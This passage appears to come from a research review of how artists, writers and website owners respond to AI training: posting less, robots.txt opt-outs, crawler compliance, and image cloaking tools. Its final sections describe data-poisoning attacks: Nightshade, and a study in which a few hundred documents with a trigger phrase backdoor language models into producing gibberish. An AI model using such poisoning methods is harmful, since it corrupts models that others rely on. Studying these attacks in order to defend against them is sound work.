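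Lin argues that lost attention does not explain why digital artists posted less on DeviantArt, because each digital artwork drew about as many views and downloads as before. But the estimate for views is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about a quarter, and artists can stop posting because they expect to lose their audience. The evidence from Instagram is stronger. Among 1,467 artists who posted on both sites, digital artists cut back on DeviantArt but not detectably on Instagram. If image generators in general had discouraged them, they should have posted less on both.

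Something about DeviantArt itself therefore seems to have driven them away. It may have been how the company handled training, but AI images were also filling the site, and some new members who used AI were posting hundreds of works a month. The artists who cut back don't appear to have kept their best work off DeviantArt. Works they posted on both sites got more likes on Instagram than works they posted only on Instagram, by about the same margin before and after DreamUp.

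The Chinese art site Lofter launched an image generator in March 2023. According to Lin, an early analysis by Huang, Fu and Ghose found that artists then posted 40 to 50 percent fewer works, and that the drop persisted after Lofter removed the generator. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* reports that activity fell on Lofter after the launch and rose on Graffiti Kingdom, another Chinese site, after it banned AI-generated art. The study attributes both changes to what the policies signaled about each site's commitment to human artists and the competition those artists could expect. In their posts, artists complained about being replaced, the poor quality of AI art and copyright infringement, and only the copyright complaint has much to do with training.

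Graffiti Kingdom's ban also kept AI pictures off the site but didn't stop anyone from training on the human ones. Artists who posted more because of it were presumably responding to weaker competition or to the site's attitude. But Huang, Fu and Ghose's early analysis, as Peukert and colleagues summarize it, found that artists who stayed became more active, while those with copyright concerns became less active. That would make sense if the second group cared about training, which the ban did not stop.

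### What competition can do

In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, a large site for anime- and manga-style art. They examined the effect of a prominent image generator's launch, not of a decision by Pixiv to train on its members' work. Among artists who did not adopt AI as a main tool, illustrators uploaded significantly less after the launch, while comic artists' uploads changed less.

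An AI developer can copy a comic as easily as an illustration, so a dislike of training should have affected comic artists and illustrators alike. But comic artists faced less competition from AI, which was a poorer substitute for their work because the pictures in a comic have to match closely in style. Illustrators also lost bookmarks, which measure viewers' attention. Those who drew characters from franchises flooded with AI images (the researchers have in mind franchises like Pokémon) cut back the most. Illustrators who faced more AI competition also began avoiding tags common on AI images and drew from a wider range of franchises, perhaps to find a less crowded market.

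Some of these illustrators may also have resented the training, especially if AI images resembled their own. But the pattern on Pixiv follows competition closely enough to show that artists can withdraw work even when a site hasn't changed how it treats training. The declines on DeviantArt and Lofter are therefore weak evidence about the effect of training alone. The Unsplash study is much better evidence, despite the doubts about the size of the effect, because it compared people whose work was in a commercial training set with people whose work had narrowly missed it.

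A European Parliament study for policymakers (2025) makes the stronger claim that creators who learn their work is used for training "reduce output afterwards". But people who cut back on Unsplash and DeviantArt kept posting on Instagram, which suggests that they published less on one site rather than made less work. A developer that relied on Unsplash would still lose the photographs they no longer posted there.

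### Writers and programmers

The evidence on text is much weaker because researchers have had no equivalent of Unsplash's near-random selection. They have mainly interviewed writers, followed protests, and measured declines that probably have another cause.

For *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, Gero, Desai and colleagues (2025) interviewed 33 writers in North America, including novelists, poets, essayists and fan fiction writers. Many disliked companies profiting from their work without asking, but few described holding anything back. One poet said that if a developer asked for consent, they would keep some pieces out of the training data until they had "gotten the value out of them". Another writer wanted to share work with people but was not ready to put even a little of it "into the algorithm". A third had begun posting fewer story ideas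 on social media, but did so because winning awards had made the ideas seem more valuable.

Most of these writers felt they had little choice. One novelist found their work in Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers had used for training, and wrote to their agent. The agent had received the same message dozens of times that week and knew of no way to opt out. Novelists who stop publishing lose readers and income, which is a bigger loss than a photographer faces by no longer uploading to one free website.

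Many also thought their own contribution was too small to matter. One described it as "a little drop of water in a huge ocean". In the dictator experiments, people who supplied a small share of the data took less care over what an algorithm learned. These writers seem to have similarly concluded that withholding their work would make little difference.

Some writers wanted to be in the data. One novelist was delighted to have influenced "the way this machine thinks" and wondered whether that would be their place in history. Some writers from racial groups underrepresented in both literature and AI output wanted to contribute to make models more diverse. If such writers stayed in the training data while others left, the data could gain voices that models now lack. But Gero and colleagues chose their interviewees for variety, so the interviews can't show how common any of these attitudes is,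 and they didn't track what anyone published.

In 2023, moderators of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes the programming site Stack Overflow, stopped work. Users signed petitions, and some moved to Codidact, a community-run site. Training on users' answers was at most part of the dispute. The Community Data Science Collective's *AI Didn't Start the Fire* draws on more than 2,000 messages and 14 interviews about the conflict. The immediate cause was the company's policy on AI-generated answers, which it had introduced without consulting moderators, after years of complaints about how it made decisions.

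A protest in May 2024 was more directly about training. After Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI, some users deleted or overwrote their answers. Moderators restored answers and suspended some of these users, so the protest probably removed little from the data. The press reported individual cases, which don't show how many people took part or how many others quietly stopped answering.

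Stack Overflow has lost contributions. By one account that the Community Data Science Collective cites, it now gets about as much new content as it did when it launched in 2008. The most likely cause is that programmers ask chatbots instead. According to *Good Question!* (2026), activity on Stack Overflow fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, but Reddit's programming communities, where members have stronger social ties, had no comparable drop. AI developers have used posts from both sites, so if people were leaving because of training, activity on Reddit should have dropped too.

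*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2025) compared articles that resembled what ChatGPT would write on the subject with articles that didn't. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, editing fell more on the similar articles, at least among popular ones that were fairly new. An objection to training can't easily explain this difference, because all Wikipedia articles are equally open to crawlers. It also can't easily explain why the number of readers fell more on the similar articles, since readers have no work to withhold.

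People can contribute less without the quality of their contributions falling. *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* presents an economic model of people who contribute to a shared resource, such as a collection of answers. In the model, AI learns from their contributions and produces similar ones, which gives people more reason to make contributions that take more effort, so overall quality rises. Peukert and colleagues cite a Stack Overflow study by Quinn and Gutt that fits this prediction. It found that users contributed less after generative AI arrived, but the quality of their contributions improved. If the missing posts are mostly routine questions that a chatbot can already answer, their absence harms future models less than the fall in numbers suggests.

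## Who blocks AI crawlers, and what does that remove from the data?

A photographer who objects to AI training can stop uploading. A website owner can instead leave everything online for human visitors and ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away, usually by adding a few lines to the site's robots.txt file.

### How a site opts out

Suppose the owner of a gardening forum wants people to find its tomato threads through ChatGPT's search feature but doesn't want OpenAI to train on them. She could publish this file:

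```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

Each "User-agent" line names a crawler, and the lines under it apply to that crawler. GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI. Every page address on the forum starts with a slash, so "Disallow: /" is a request that GPTBot fetch nothing. OAI-SearchBot collects pages for OpenAI's search engine, and "Allow: /" permits it to fetch everything. The asterisk covers all crawlers that the file doesn't name, and the last line is a request that they skip the drafts folder. OAI-SearchBot may still fetch the drafts, because a named crawler follows only the lines under its own name.

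The file doesn't block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, so OpenAI could still get the threads that way. To refuse training in general, the owner would have to name every training crawler and add new ones as they appear. Google's main crawler, Googlebot, gathers pages for both search and AI training, so blocking it could remove the forum from Google's results. As Cloudflare (2025) explains, owners who want to refuse only the training have to disallow "Google-Extended" instead. Google checks the file for that name, but no crawler uses it.

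Site owners also control robots.txt, though they often didn't write what is on their sites. A forum member who explains why tomatoes split has no say in the forum's robots.txt, and if someone copies her answer to another site, that site's robots.txt applies to the copy.

Newer signals let site owners refuse a particular use of their content without having to know the crawlers' names. With Content Signals, which Cloudflare introduced in September 2025, an owner adds a line such as "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no" to robots.txt. The TDM (text and data mining) Reservation Protocol lets publishers refuse use of single pages or files as well as whole sites. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has drafted a standard called AI Preferences. It has separate settings for training, AI output and search, according to a comparison in *Yes,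 But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026).

Few sites use the text and data mining (TDM) protocol. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) looked for opt-outs on the national webs of Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and found TDM files with an opt-out on no more than 173 domains in any one country. More than 93 percent of opt-outs in each country relied mainly on crawler names or Content Signals.

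### The law behind the signals

In the European Union, these signals can have legal force. The 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including commercial AI developers, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. This permission does not apply if the rightholder has "expressly reserved" this use in an appropriate manner, "such as machine-readable means". The AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to identify and respect these reservations.

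As of October 2026, Lawenda reports, it was unsettled which signals count as a valid objection. The European Commission had consulted on a list of accepted protocols but not published one. Polish law requires a machine-readable format with metadata, while Slovak law doesn't prescribe a form. An Amsterdam court found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. In a case about a search engine, a Budapest court accepted robots.txt as a valid objection. In a German dispute between a photographer and LAION, a nonprofit that publishes image datasets, one court suggested that a refusal in ordinary language might be machine-readable, and the appeal court called the question disputed. A Hungarian court had asked the EU's Court of Justice the more basic questions of whether training a language model involves copying at all and whether the 2019 exception applies to it,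 and the case was still pending.

### Whose decision is an opt-out?

The directive assumes that an opt-out is a rightholder's decision. To check who had made that decision, Lawenda visited every site that Common Crawl had recorded under the five national domains in the summer of 2026, plus some extra Polish ones. About 3.4 million sites responded. The share that opted out ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic.

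Czech sites refuse AI training at about five times the rate of German ones, but most of the difference comes from one company, so it doesn't show that Czech site owners object five times as much. Shoptet, a platform for online shops, writes its Czech and Slovak customers' robots.txt files. In August or early September 2026, it began adding a Content Signals line that refuses training. Merchants can change the line in their settings, and about 60 percent of Shoptet's Czech shops had it in October. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would be 0.84 percent.

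Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users. Defaults set by platforms and hosting companies accounted for 78 percent of Czech opt-outs, 71 percent of Slovak ones and 15 to 20 percent of those in the other three countries.

A default setting is weak evidence of a site owner's decision. A Czech merchant whose shop gave no signal about AI in July but refused training by October may have read Shoptet's help page and agreed with the setting, or may never have heard of it. Her file looks the same either way. Not knowing seems more common, because settings that were on by default reached 60 to 95 percent of a platform's sites, while settings that owners had to switch on reached at most 2.1 percent. If most owners had firm views about training, the default would matter much less. The lack of an opt-out is likewise weak evidence of consent. If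 the merchant didn't know about the setting, she hasn't changed her behavior in response to AI training, even though her shop may drop out of the data.

The measured share of opt-outs that come from defaults is probably too high, though. Common Crawl doesn't crawl sites that block its crawler, so a list drawn from its archive leaves out many of the sites that object most clearly. Slovakia's registry publishes all its registered domains, and Lawenda drew 10,000 of them at random to measure the error. In that sample, 4.30 percent of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94 percent on the Common Crawl list. Defaults made up 30 percent of the opt-outs in the sample, compared with 71 percent on the list. Lists for the other countries may have similar gaps, but their registries don't publish the domains needed to check.

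Even so, few site owners write an opt-out themselves. When Lawenda ignored trivial differences between files on the Common Crawl lists, only 0.23 to 0.44 percent of sites had an opt-out that seemed to be their own, and software had generated some of those.

Popular sites opt out far more often. Sites on Tranco, a worldwide popularity ranking, opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked sites in the same country. Of the 131 German sites in the top 10,000, 31 percent opted out. Opt-outs therefore affect a larger share of text than of sites. Lawenda cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues of websites in three AI training collections. In 2024, they found restrictive rules on 26.5 percent of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text, compared with 3.4 percent of a random sample.

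Some popular sites also remove blocks. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, followed about 40,000 consistently popular sites and counted 484 that lifted restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had licensed their content to OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith. These publishers may have used blocks partly to get paid. Their articles could then reach OpenAI's models but stay out of other companies' models.

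### Reputable news sites and misinformation sites

News publishers block AI crawlers more than almost anyone else, but reputable news sites do so far more often than misinformation sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones fully blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation ones. The rate for reputable sites rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to nearly 60 percent in May 2025, while the rate for misinformation sites stayed below 10 percent.

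If a developer dropped every site that blocks any AI crawler, misinformation sites would rise from 13 percent of the sites with a robots.txt file (493 of 3,672) to 26 percent of those remaining (448 of 1,719). This is close to the worst case, because many sites block only some crawlers, developers can license the news they lose, and their quality filters may discard much of the misinformation. The calculation is also rough because it counts a large newspaper and a small conspiracy site as one site each.

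The true gap may be narrower because some sites refuse requests from AI crawlers at the server, which doesn't show up in robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 16.9 percent of the reputable sites and 9.8 percent of the misinformation sites did this to two of Anthropic's crawlers.

Misinformation sites may have fewer staff to maintain robots.txt files, or less to gain from protecting their text. Some operators may want AI companies to have it. Liu and colleagues found several right-wing misinformation sites among the 79 popular sites that explicitly allowed GPTBot, and suggest that the operators of these sites hope to spread their claims through language models. The 79 also included shopping sites.

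### Artists who can't edit the file

Many individual creators want to block AI crawlers but can't. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists recruited through professional networks. More than 97 percent wanted a way to block AI crawlers, but 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt. Of the 38 who knew about it and had their own website, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine said they had no control over the file.

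The researchers then looked at the websites of 1,182 members of two American artists' associations. More than three quarters of the sites ran on one of eight hosting services, and of these only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt. None of the artists with that version had done so. The researchers tried the controls themselves and found them confusing. Another host, Carbonmade, blocked two AI crawlers by default for all its customers.

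Squarespace offered a simple switch for blocking AI crawlers, and 17 percent of the artists who used Squarespace had turned it on. In Lawenda's five countries, only 0.19 percent of Squarespace sites used that setting. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ in nationality as well as profession, but a gap this large suggests that people with a strong reason to care about training do act when it is easy. Squarespace leaves the switch off by default, so the artists' 17 percent is much better evidence of deliberate decisions than Shoptet's 60 percent. It is still well below the 75 percent of artists who, after first learning about robots.txt from the survey, said they were likely to use it.

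### Which crawlers comply?

In the survey, 77 percent of the artists new to robots.txt doubted that AI companies would respect it. To test this, Liu and colleagues built two small websites that disallowed all AI crawlers in robots.txt and recorded which ones visited between September 2024 and March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited, and seven obeyed. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and ignored it. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for ChatGPT users, visited once without reading the file, but it obeyed when the researchers prompted ChatGPT to open their pages.

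Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested more crawlers on a busy website at their university. They tightened its robots.txt file in steps, leaving each version up for two weeks. The last version barred all but eight crawlers, most of them from search engines. A barred crawler was allowed to request only the robots.txt file, so the researchers measured compliance as the share of its requests that went to that file.

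| Crawler | Company | Obeyed on the two small sites | Compliance under the university's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | Did not visit | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 3% |

The two studies disagree about Apple's crawler, perhaps partly because of impostors. Any crawler can give a false name, and Kim and colleagues found signs that some did. GPTBot complied less often when the robots.txt file was more complicated, with only 31 percent of its requests complying when the university closed everything except one folder.

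OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers seem to respect a plain refusal, at least as of early 2025, but lesser-known programs often don't. Liu and colleagues found that apps in ChatGPT's store fetched pages with 23 outside crawlers, only one of which reliably read and obeyed robots.txt. Kim and colleagues measured 1 percent compliance with the total ban among headless browsers, which load pages without a screen and often disguise a crawler.

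A site that doesn't trust crawlers to comply with an opt-out can refuse to send them its pages. In late 2024, 14 percent of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked Anthropic's crawlers this way, according to Liu and colleagues, and only 2 percent of those sites also named the crawlers in robots.txt. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reported in July 2025 that more than a million customers had turned on its tool for blocking AI crawlers. Lawenda's survey couldn't detect such blocks, so the share of sites that keep AI crawlers out is higher than the share with an opt-out.

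### Does blocking cost readers?

A site that blocks AI crawlers may lose visitors who would have found it through a chatbot. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) covers 30 newspaper sites, about three quarters of which had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point since mid-2023. Like the Unsplash study, it uses difference-in-differences, comparing sites that blocked an AI crawler with sites that had not blocked one yet or never did.

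In the six weeks after blocking, weekly visits were about 7 percent lower than the comparison predicted, though the true drop could be anywhere from 1 to 13 percent. To check whether this drop was only missing crawler visits, the researchers also used a panel that records only people's browsing. That estimate was similar, but too imprecise to show that sites lost human readers. After about 20 weeks, the researchers could no longer distinguish the overall effect from zero, and in a larger sample they found no clear drop among publishers outside the top 50.

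Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mention a blocked publisher less often, so fewer people think of visiting it. Blocking training crawlers is unlikely to have this effect within six weeks, because it can't change models already in use. An effect that fast would have to come from blocking the crawlers that fetch pages for live answers, but chatbots sent publishers few readers at the time. The study also stops in May 2024, when Google began to put AI-written summaries above its search results, so it can't show how many readers publishers lose by blocking now that many more people get their news from AI.

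A site that blocks AI crawlers may lose few visitors directly. Cloudflare estimated that in June 2025 OpenAI fetched about 1,700 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, while Anthropic fetched 73,000 and Google 14.

### What a model loses

Blocking a crawler today doesn't remove the copies it made earlier. Common Crawl obeys the robots.txt file in place when it visits, so its archive contains many pages from sites that have since opted out. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a developer also honors those later opt-outs.

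Researchers started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages drawn from Common Crawl. They removed every document from sites that, as of January 2025, blocked all crawlers or any of about a dozen AI crawlers. This removed 8 percent of the collection's tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The sites that lost the most pages were mainly news, science and health sites. The filtering reduced the share of news articles in the collection and increased the share of personal blogs.

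The researchers then trained two small models, one on the full collection and one on the reduced collection. Each had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. On ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on all the data averaged 42.5 percent, and the model trained without the opted-out pages averaged 42.8 percent. This difference is almost certainly noise. It comes largely from one test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where the model trained on less data scored 5 points higher for no apparent reason.

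A third model was also trained without 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out. This removed another 4 percent of the tokens, and the model averaged 42.6. Fan and colleagues saw no decline, even on questions about politics and recent changes in the world. They think other sites supply the missing information, partly by republishing the same articles. In the full collection, 0.354 percent of documents shared a long passage with a page from the New York Times. Removing the opted-out sites, including the Times itself, lowered that share to 0.267 percent. Even if a newspaper blocks every crawler, copies of its articles on other people's blogs can therefore still end up in the training data.

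The model trained without opted-out pages was weaker on facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and it was easier to fool with false claims written to mislead language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help a model resist such claims. If so, the imbalance between reputable and misinformation sites could matter even where general knowledge holds up. But this is their guess, and they didn't test it by putting back only the newspapers and repeating the comparison from scratch.

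In a different experiment, the researchers trained models without opted-out pages, then added back those from one field at a time for the last stretch of training. Adding back medical sites such as WebMD and Healthline raised the longest-trained model's score from 61.4 to 63.0 percent on questions about biomedical research, and from 44.5 to 46.9 percent on a test of health and science claims. Adding back news or mathematics and science sites made no consistent difference.

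There is some doubt about the medical effect because, in a version with much less training, the same pages slightly lowered the score on biomedical research, from 57.4 to 57.0 percent. The medical sites also supplied about 10 billion tokens, compared with about 1 billion from news and 1.4 billion from mathematics and science, so medicine may have stood out partly because the researchers had much more of it to add.

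None of these tests measured values. The closest one covered everyday social situations, where the right answer depends on common sense about how people behave. A model could do equally well on all of them and still have learned a different view of what is fair, because the data would still contain other copies of well-known facts but might lose the views of the people who left.

Small models also absorb fewer details than large ones, as Fan and colleagues point out, so a large model might lose more when pages disappear. Apertus, a family of models from Swiss universities, offers some evidence at a larger scale. Its developers applied the January 2025 opt-outs to older crawls as well and trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that on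 tests in many languages, Apertus matched or beat models of similar size whose developers don't disclose their data. A developer can evidently honor opt-outs and still build a capable large model. These comparisons don't show how much better Apertus would be with the missing pages, because the other models also differ in design, languages and training methods.

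## Can people make their work useless or harmful to a model?

Artists who can't keep crawlers away from their pictures can change the pictures instead. In September 2022, professional artists asked computer scientists at the University of Chicago for help against image generators. The team released two free programs, Glaze in 2023 and Nightshade in January 2024. By mid-2025, people had downloaded them more than 8.8 million times, according to the project page of LightShed, a program that removes their effects.

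Many artists saw posting less as the alternative. In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,156 artists, over 95 percent of whom posted work online. Of those who did, 53 percent expected to post less or take work down because of AI, if they hadn't already. More than half of that group thought doing so would significantly affect their careers.

### How a cloak works

Glaze is a defense against one kind of copying, in which someone downloads about 20 of an artist's pictures and uses them to fine-tune an image generator. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a few examples, and here it takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. The generator can then draw new subjects in something close to the artist's style.

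An image generator turns each training picture into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its content and style. Glaze makes a small change to the pixels that produces a large change in the features. To alter a charcoal portrait, for example, Glaze first has a model redraw it in a very different style, such as Jackson Pollock's. It then adjusts the pixels of the original until its features resemble those of the redrawn version, while keeping the visible difference below a limit. People still see a charcoal portrait, but a generator fine-tuned on such pictures learns to connect the artist's name with a style closer to Pollock's.

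As a formula, Glaze chooses the change δ that solves

minimize Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), subject to |δ| < p

Here x is the original picture, and δ is the cloak that Glaze adds to its pixels. T is the target style, and Ω(x, T) is x redrawn in that style. Φ is the part of an image model that turns a picture into features, and Dist is the distance between two sets of features. |δ| is how different the cloaked picture looks to a person, as estimated by software designed to match human judgment, and p is the limit on that difference. A higher p gives stronger protection but makes the cloak more visible.

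The redrawn portrait shows the same face in the same position, so its features differ from the original's mainly in style. Earlier cloaks, designed to defeat facial recognition, shifted all of a picture's features. They used much of the permitted change on shapes and positions, which the artist doesn't need to hide from a copyist.

### The original tests

To test Glaze, the Chicago team fine-tuned models to copy 13 artists, four of them living. Artists from the survey, 151 of whom also took a longer one, compared four copies with four originals and rated the protection on a five-point scale. Counting the top two ratings as success, protection succeeded less than 5 percent of the time without Glaze and more than 93 percent of the time with it, at a cloaking strength (p) of 0.05. It still succeeded 87 percent of the time when only a quarter of the artist's pictures were cloaked. Over 92 percent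 of the artists were willing to post pictures cloaked at a p of 0.05, and almost a third would accept 0.2, which leaves marks that anyone can see.

These artists had reason to hope that Glaze worked. The team recruited them through professional networks that were campaigning against AI copying, and 88 percent wanted to use the tool. The researchers also asked them to rate the protection, which is more leading than asking which of two copies looks more like the original.

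Glaze does little to a model trained on billions of images, because one artist's cloaked pictures are a tiny part of the data. Nightshade is meant to damage such a model for everyone who uses it. It alters pictures in a similar way, but toward a different object instead of a different style, so that a photograph of a dog has the features of a cat. If enough of these pictures carry the caption "dog", the model starts drawing cats when someone asks for a dog.

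In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argued that poisoning can work even against very large datasets because few images concern any one subject. In a collection of 600 million images, more than 92 percent of subjects were each linked to fewer than 240,000. The researchers trained one image generator from scratch on a million images and updated three existing ones with 100,000 new images each. Adding about 100 poisoned pictures of a subject was usually enough to make a model draw the wrong thing, as judged by an image classifier and by 185 people recruited online. Poisoning "dog" also spoiled "puppy" and "husky". When the team poisoned 250 subjects with 100 pictures each, one generator's output became barely usable for any subject.

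An attack on a large model trained from scratch would take far more than 100 poisoned pictures. In the generator that the team trained from scratch, the number needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures of related things, and averaged 2 percent of it. Dogs make up about 0.1 percent of a typical training collection, or 600,000 pictures in 600 million, so an attack on dogs would take about 12,000 poisoned pictures. The attack on 250 subjects used 25,000 poisoned pictures, a fifth of all the new images if the team added them to its usual 100,000 clean ones. Nobody appears to have shown publicly that Nightshade has damaged a commercial model.

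### Later tests removed the cloaks

The first attempts to remove Glaze's cloaks were disputed. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the Chicago team objected that one of them, IMPRESS, relied on automatic scores and worked poorly on living artists' styles.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) answered both objections in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They cloaked pictures by five historical and five contemporary artists with Glaze and two similar tools, cleaned the pictures with ordinary image-processing software, and fine-tuned a generator on the results. Paid online workers compared its copies with copies made from uncloaked pictures. The workers would never prefer the copy from the cleaned pictures if the cloak still worked perfectly, and would prefer it half the time if the cloak no longer had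 any effect. With the best cleaning method, they preferred it more than 40 percent of the time for the median artist with all three tools. The method worked about equally well on historical and contemporary artists.

Glaze was also weaker than the Chicago team had reported, even when nobody tried to remove it. Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned on cloaked pictures with a standard script, not the one the Chicago team had tested, and the workers preferred the resulting copies 30 percent of the time. Hönig and colleagues calculated that the Chicago team's results implied at most 10 percent. Protection also varied widely between artists, who cannot check how much they have.

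In its reply, Glaze's team accepted that the cleaning had a significant effect on the first version and some effect on version 2.0, and released version 2.1 with changes to resist it. The team also argued that cleaning damages the art, because it replaces parts of the picture with content generated by a model. Faces and heavily textured work are damaged most. But the online workers judged the final copies, which included any such damage, and still found them nearly as good. Professional artists might have judged the copies more harshly, but most of those whom Hönig and colleagues approached didn't want to take part in a study that exposed the tools' weaknesses.

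Updating a cloaking tool can't protect a picture that someone has already downloaded. The artist has to choose a cloak before posting, and a copyist can then wait for a better way to remove it. Hönig and colleagues think this disadvantage is permanent, and they worry that artists who trust a cloak will post work they would otherwise have kept back. Glaze's team replies that virus scanners and spam filters are worth having even though they sometimes fail. That comparison makes Glaze look better than it is, because an updated spam filter works on all future mail, while old cloaked pictures stay exposed. Still, artists who have to post to find work lose little by cloaking their pictures first, apart from some image quality, so the tool is more likely to hurt those who post only because they trust it.

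Developers can also discard any Nightshade pictures they detect. The Chicago team had tried several ways of detecting its own pictures, and the best caught about 47 percent of them while wrongly flagging 10 percent of clean ones. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, detected 99.98 percent of Nightshade pictures without flagging any clean ones. Their program learned what the changes look like from examples, which are easy to make because anyone can download the protection tools. It can also remove the changes, and it worked on Glaze and other tools. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), this success suggests that current cloaks are all fairly regular patterns, which makes them easier to recognize than if they varied as much as the pictures themselves.

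By early 2026, removing many cloaks no longer required a special program. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) showed that general-purpose image models could remove six kinds of protective change, including watermarks and defenses against deepfakes, without being adapted to any of them. The models did better than purpose-built removal programs in the four comparisons the researchers ran. Larger and newer models worked best, so the problem will probably grow. The researchers tried to design changes that would survive this treatment, and failed. Their user study of style protection tested Mist, a tool similar to Glaze, so it is only indirect evidence about Glaze and Nightshade.

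According to Glaze's website, the program is "not a permanent solution" and does little to protect styles that image generators have already learned well, such as Van Gogh's. But the site's list of known attacks ends in June 2024, so it omits LightShed, a later attack.

### Spoiling text

Text is harder to cloak than images because readers notice even small changes to words, while a pixel's color can change slightly without anyone noticing. People who want to spoil text have mostly replaced it or surrounded it with junk text.

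A year before Stack Overflow users overwrote their answers in 2024, Reddit users did the same to their old comments in a dispute over what the company charged for access to its data. Overwriting a post, like blocking a crawler, leaves earlier copies in place. But some developers keep only the newest of several near-identical pages, as the Olmo 3 team did. If a gardener replaces her advice about split tomatoes with nonsense and the rest of the thread stays the same, such a developer might end up with the nonsense, though its filters may then discard the page. A plausible falsehood would be more likely to get through, but it would also mislead the next person with split tomatoes. Unlike cloaking a picture, which barely changes it for human viewers, sabotaging text usually harms readers first.

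Site owners can avoid this by showing the junk only to crawlers. Nepenthes, a free program released in January 2025, traps them in an endless series of slow pages of computer-generated babble. Its developer warns that it also traps search engines' crawlers, so a site that uses it will probably disappear from search results. Cloudflare's gentler version, AI Labyrinth, serves decoy pages to crawlers that a site wants to block. Cloudflare says it fills these pages with accurate scientific information unrelated to the site, to avoid spreading falsehoods. The pages therefore waste a crawler's time without teaching a model anything wrong. Developers can limit the damage from either tool by capping how many pages they collect from one site.

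The best-known case of people deliberately spoiling what a language system learned is Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a weakness it had overlooked. Some of Tay's worst messages repeated text that users had told it to repeat, so those messages don't show that it had learned anything. Tay also posted publicly within minutes of receiving users' messages, with little to stop it. Developers of current language models collect text months in advance, filter it, and test the finished model before release. A crowd trying to spoil one of these models would have to get its text through all of those steps.

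### How many documents does it take?

That barrier might not matter much if a very small amount of text were enough to harm a model. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added a few poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a rare trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in a prompt and to behave normally otherwise.

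In tests, 250 documents, which one person could write in a week, were enough to poison models of every size, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

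This doesn't show that 250 blog posts could change a model's answers about capital punishment. The trigger phrase appeared almost nowhere else in the data, so no other text trained the models to respond to it differently. Capital punishment appears in a huge number of documents, which express conflicting views. In the Nightshade experiments, there were already many clean pictures of dogs, and the number of poisoned pictures needed rose with the number of clean ones. A near-constant number would be expected for a phrase that has no other meaning to the model, but for a subject people already write about, the number is more likely to grow with the amount of existing text.

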